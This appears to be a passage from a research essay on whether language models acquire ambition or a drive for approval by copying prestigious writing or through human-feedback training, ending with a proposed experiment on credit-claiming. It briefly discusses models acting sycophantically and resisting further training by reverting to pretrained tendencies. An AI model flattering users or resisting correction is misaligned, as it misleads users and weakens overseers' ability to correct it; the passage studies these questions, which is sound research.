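A learner that starts with no ambition can still acquire it from what it copies, because people who seek prominence are more likely to achieve it. Suppose 30% of people in a community seek prominence, and they are twice as likely as the others to become prominent. They then make up 0.6/(0.6 + 0.7), or 46%, of the prominent people. Someone who copied a prominent person's whole way of life would therefore pick up ambition more often than someone who copied a random neighbour. The same selection affects a corpus of popular writing if ambitious writers reveal their ambition in their writing.

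However, not every community esteems ambition. *The Big Man Mechanism* describes research in which prestigious people tended to be kind and even-tempered, and Jiménez and Mesoudi cite evidence that generous people gain prestige. In a community that admires modesty, copying esteemed people could make a learner less ambitious.

The copying rule is easier to separate from the other two in models than in people. A developer can train a network on the moves of famous chess champions, and the network will learn nothing about fame, because the moves contain no information about it. A model trained on text may learn to write ambitious plans or boasts. This would be a disposition of the model in ordinary use only if the model did it by default, and not just when the prompt calls for an ambitious character. Such a tendency might be hard to remove. Tice and colleagues cite research by Ji and colleagues,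 who found that language models resist further training and revert to tendencies they learned in pretraining.

Pretraining on popular text doesn't directly reward a model for winning approval, because the loss depends on how well the model predicts the text, not on whether anyone likes what it writes. Training on human feedback does reward answers people approve of, but this doesn't show that the model wants approval. It might have learned to give honest answers, which people often like, or to say whatever the user seems to want to hear, and these can look the same until people dislike the honest answer.

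Even sycophancy isn't clear evidence of a drive for approval, because some models agreed with users before any preference training and may have copied the habit from text. A large λ in the formula for V(a) can produce the same behaviour as a habit of agreeing. But a system that valued approval should look for new ways to get it when the old ones stop working, while a copied habit would tend to continue unchanged.

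A controlled experiment could separate these causes. Researchers could train models on popular or randomly chosen text, keep or remove passages about wanting recognition, and then train half of each group further on human approval. Each model would work with another agent and decide who should get the credit, and its decision would not affect the user or later rewards. If models claimed more credit only when the passages were kept, copied content would be the likely cause. If approval training increased credit-claiming even without the passages, a drive for approval would become more plausible, but the researchers would first have to check that raters hadn't just rewarded answers in which the model took credit.
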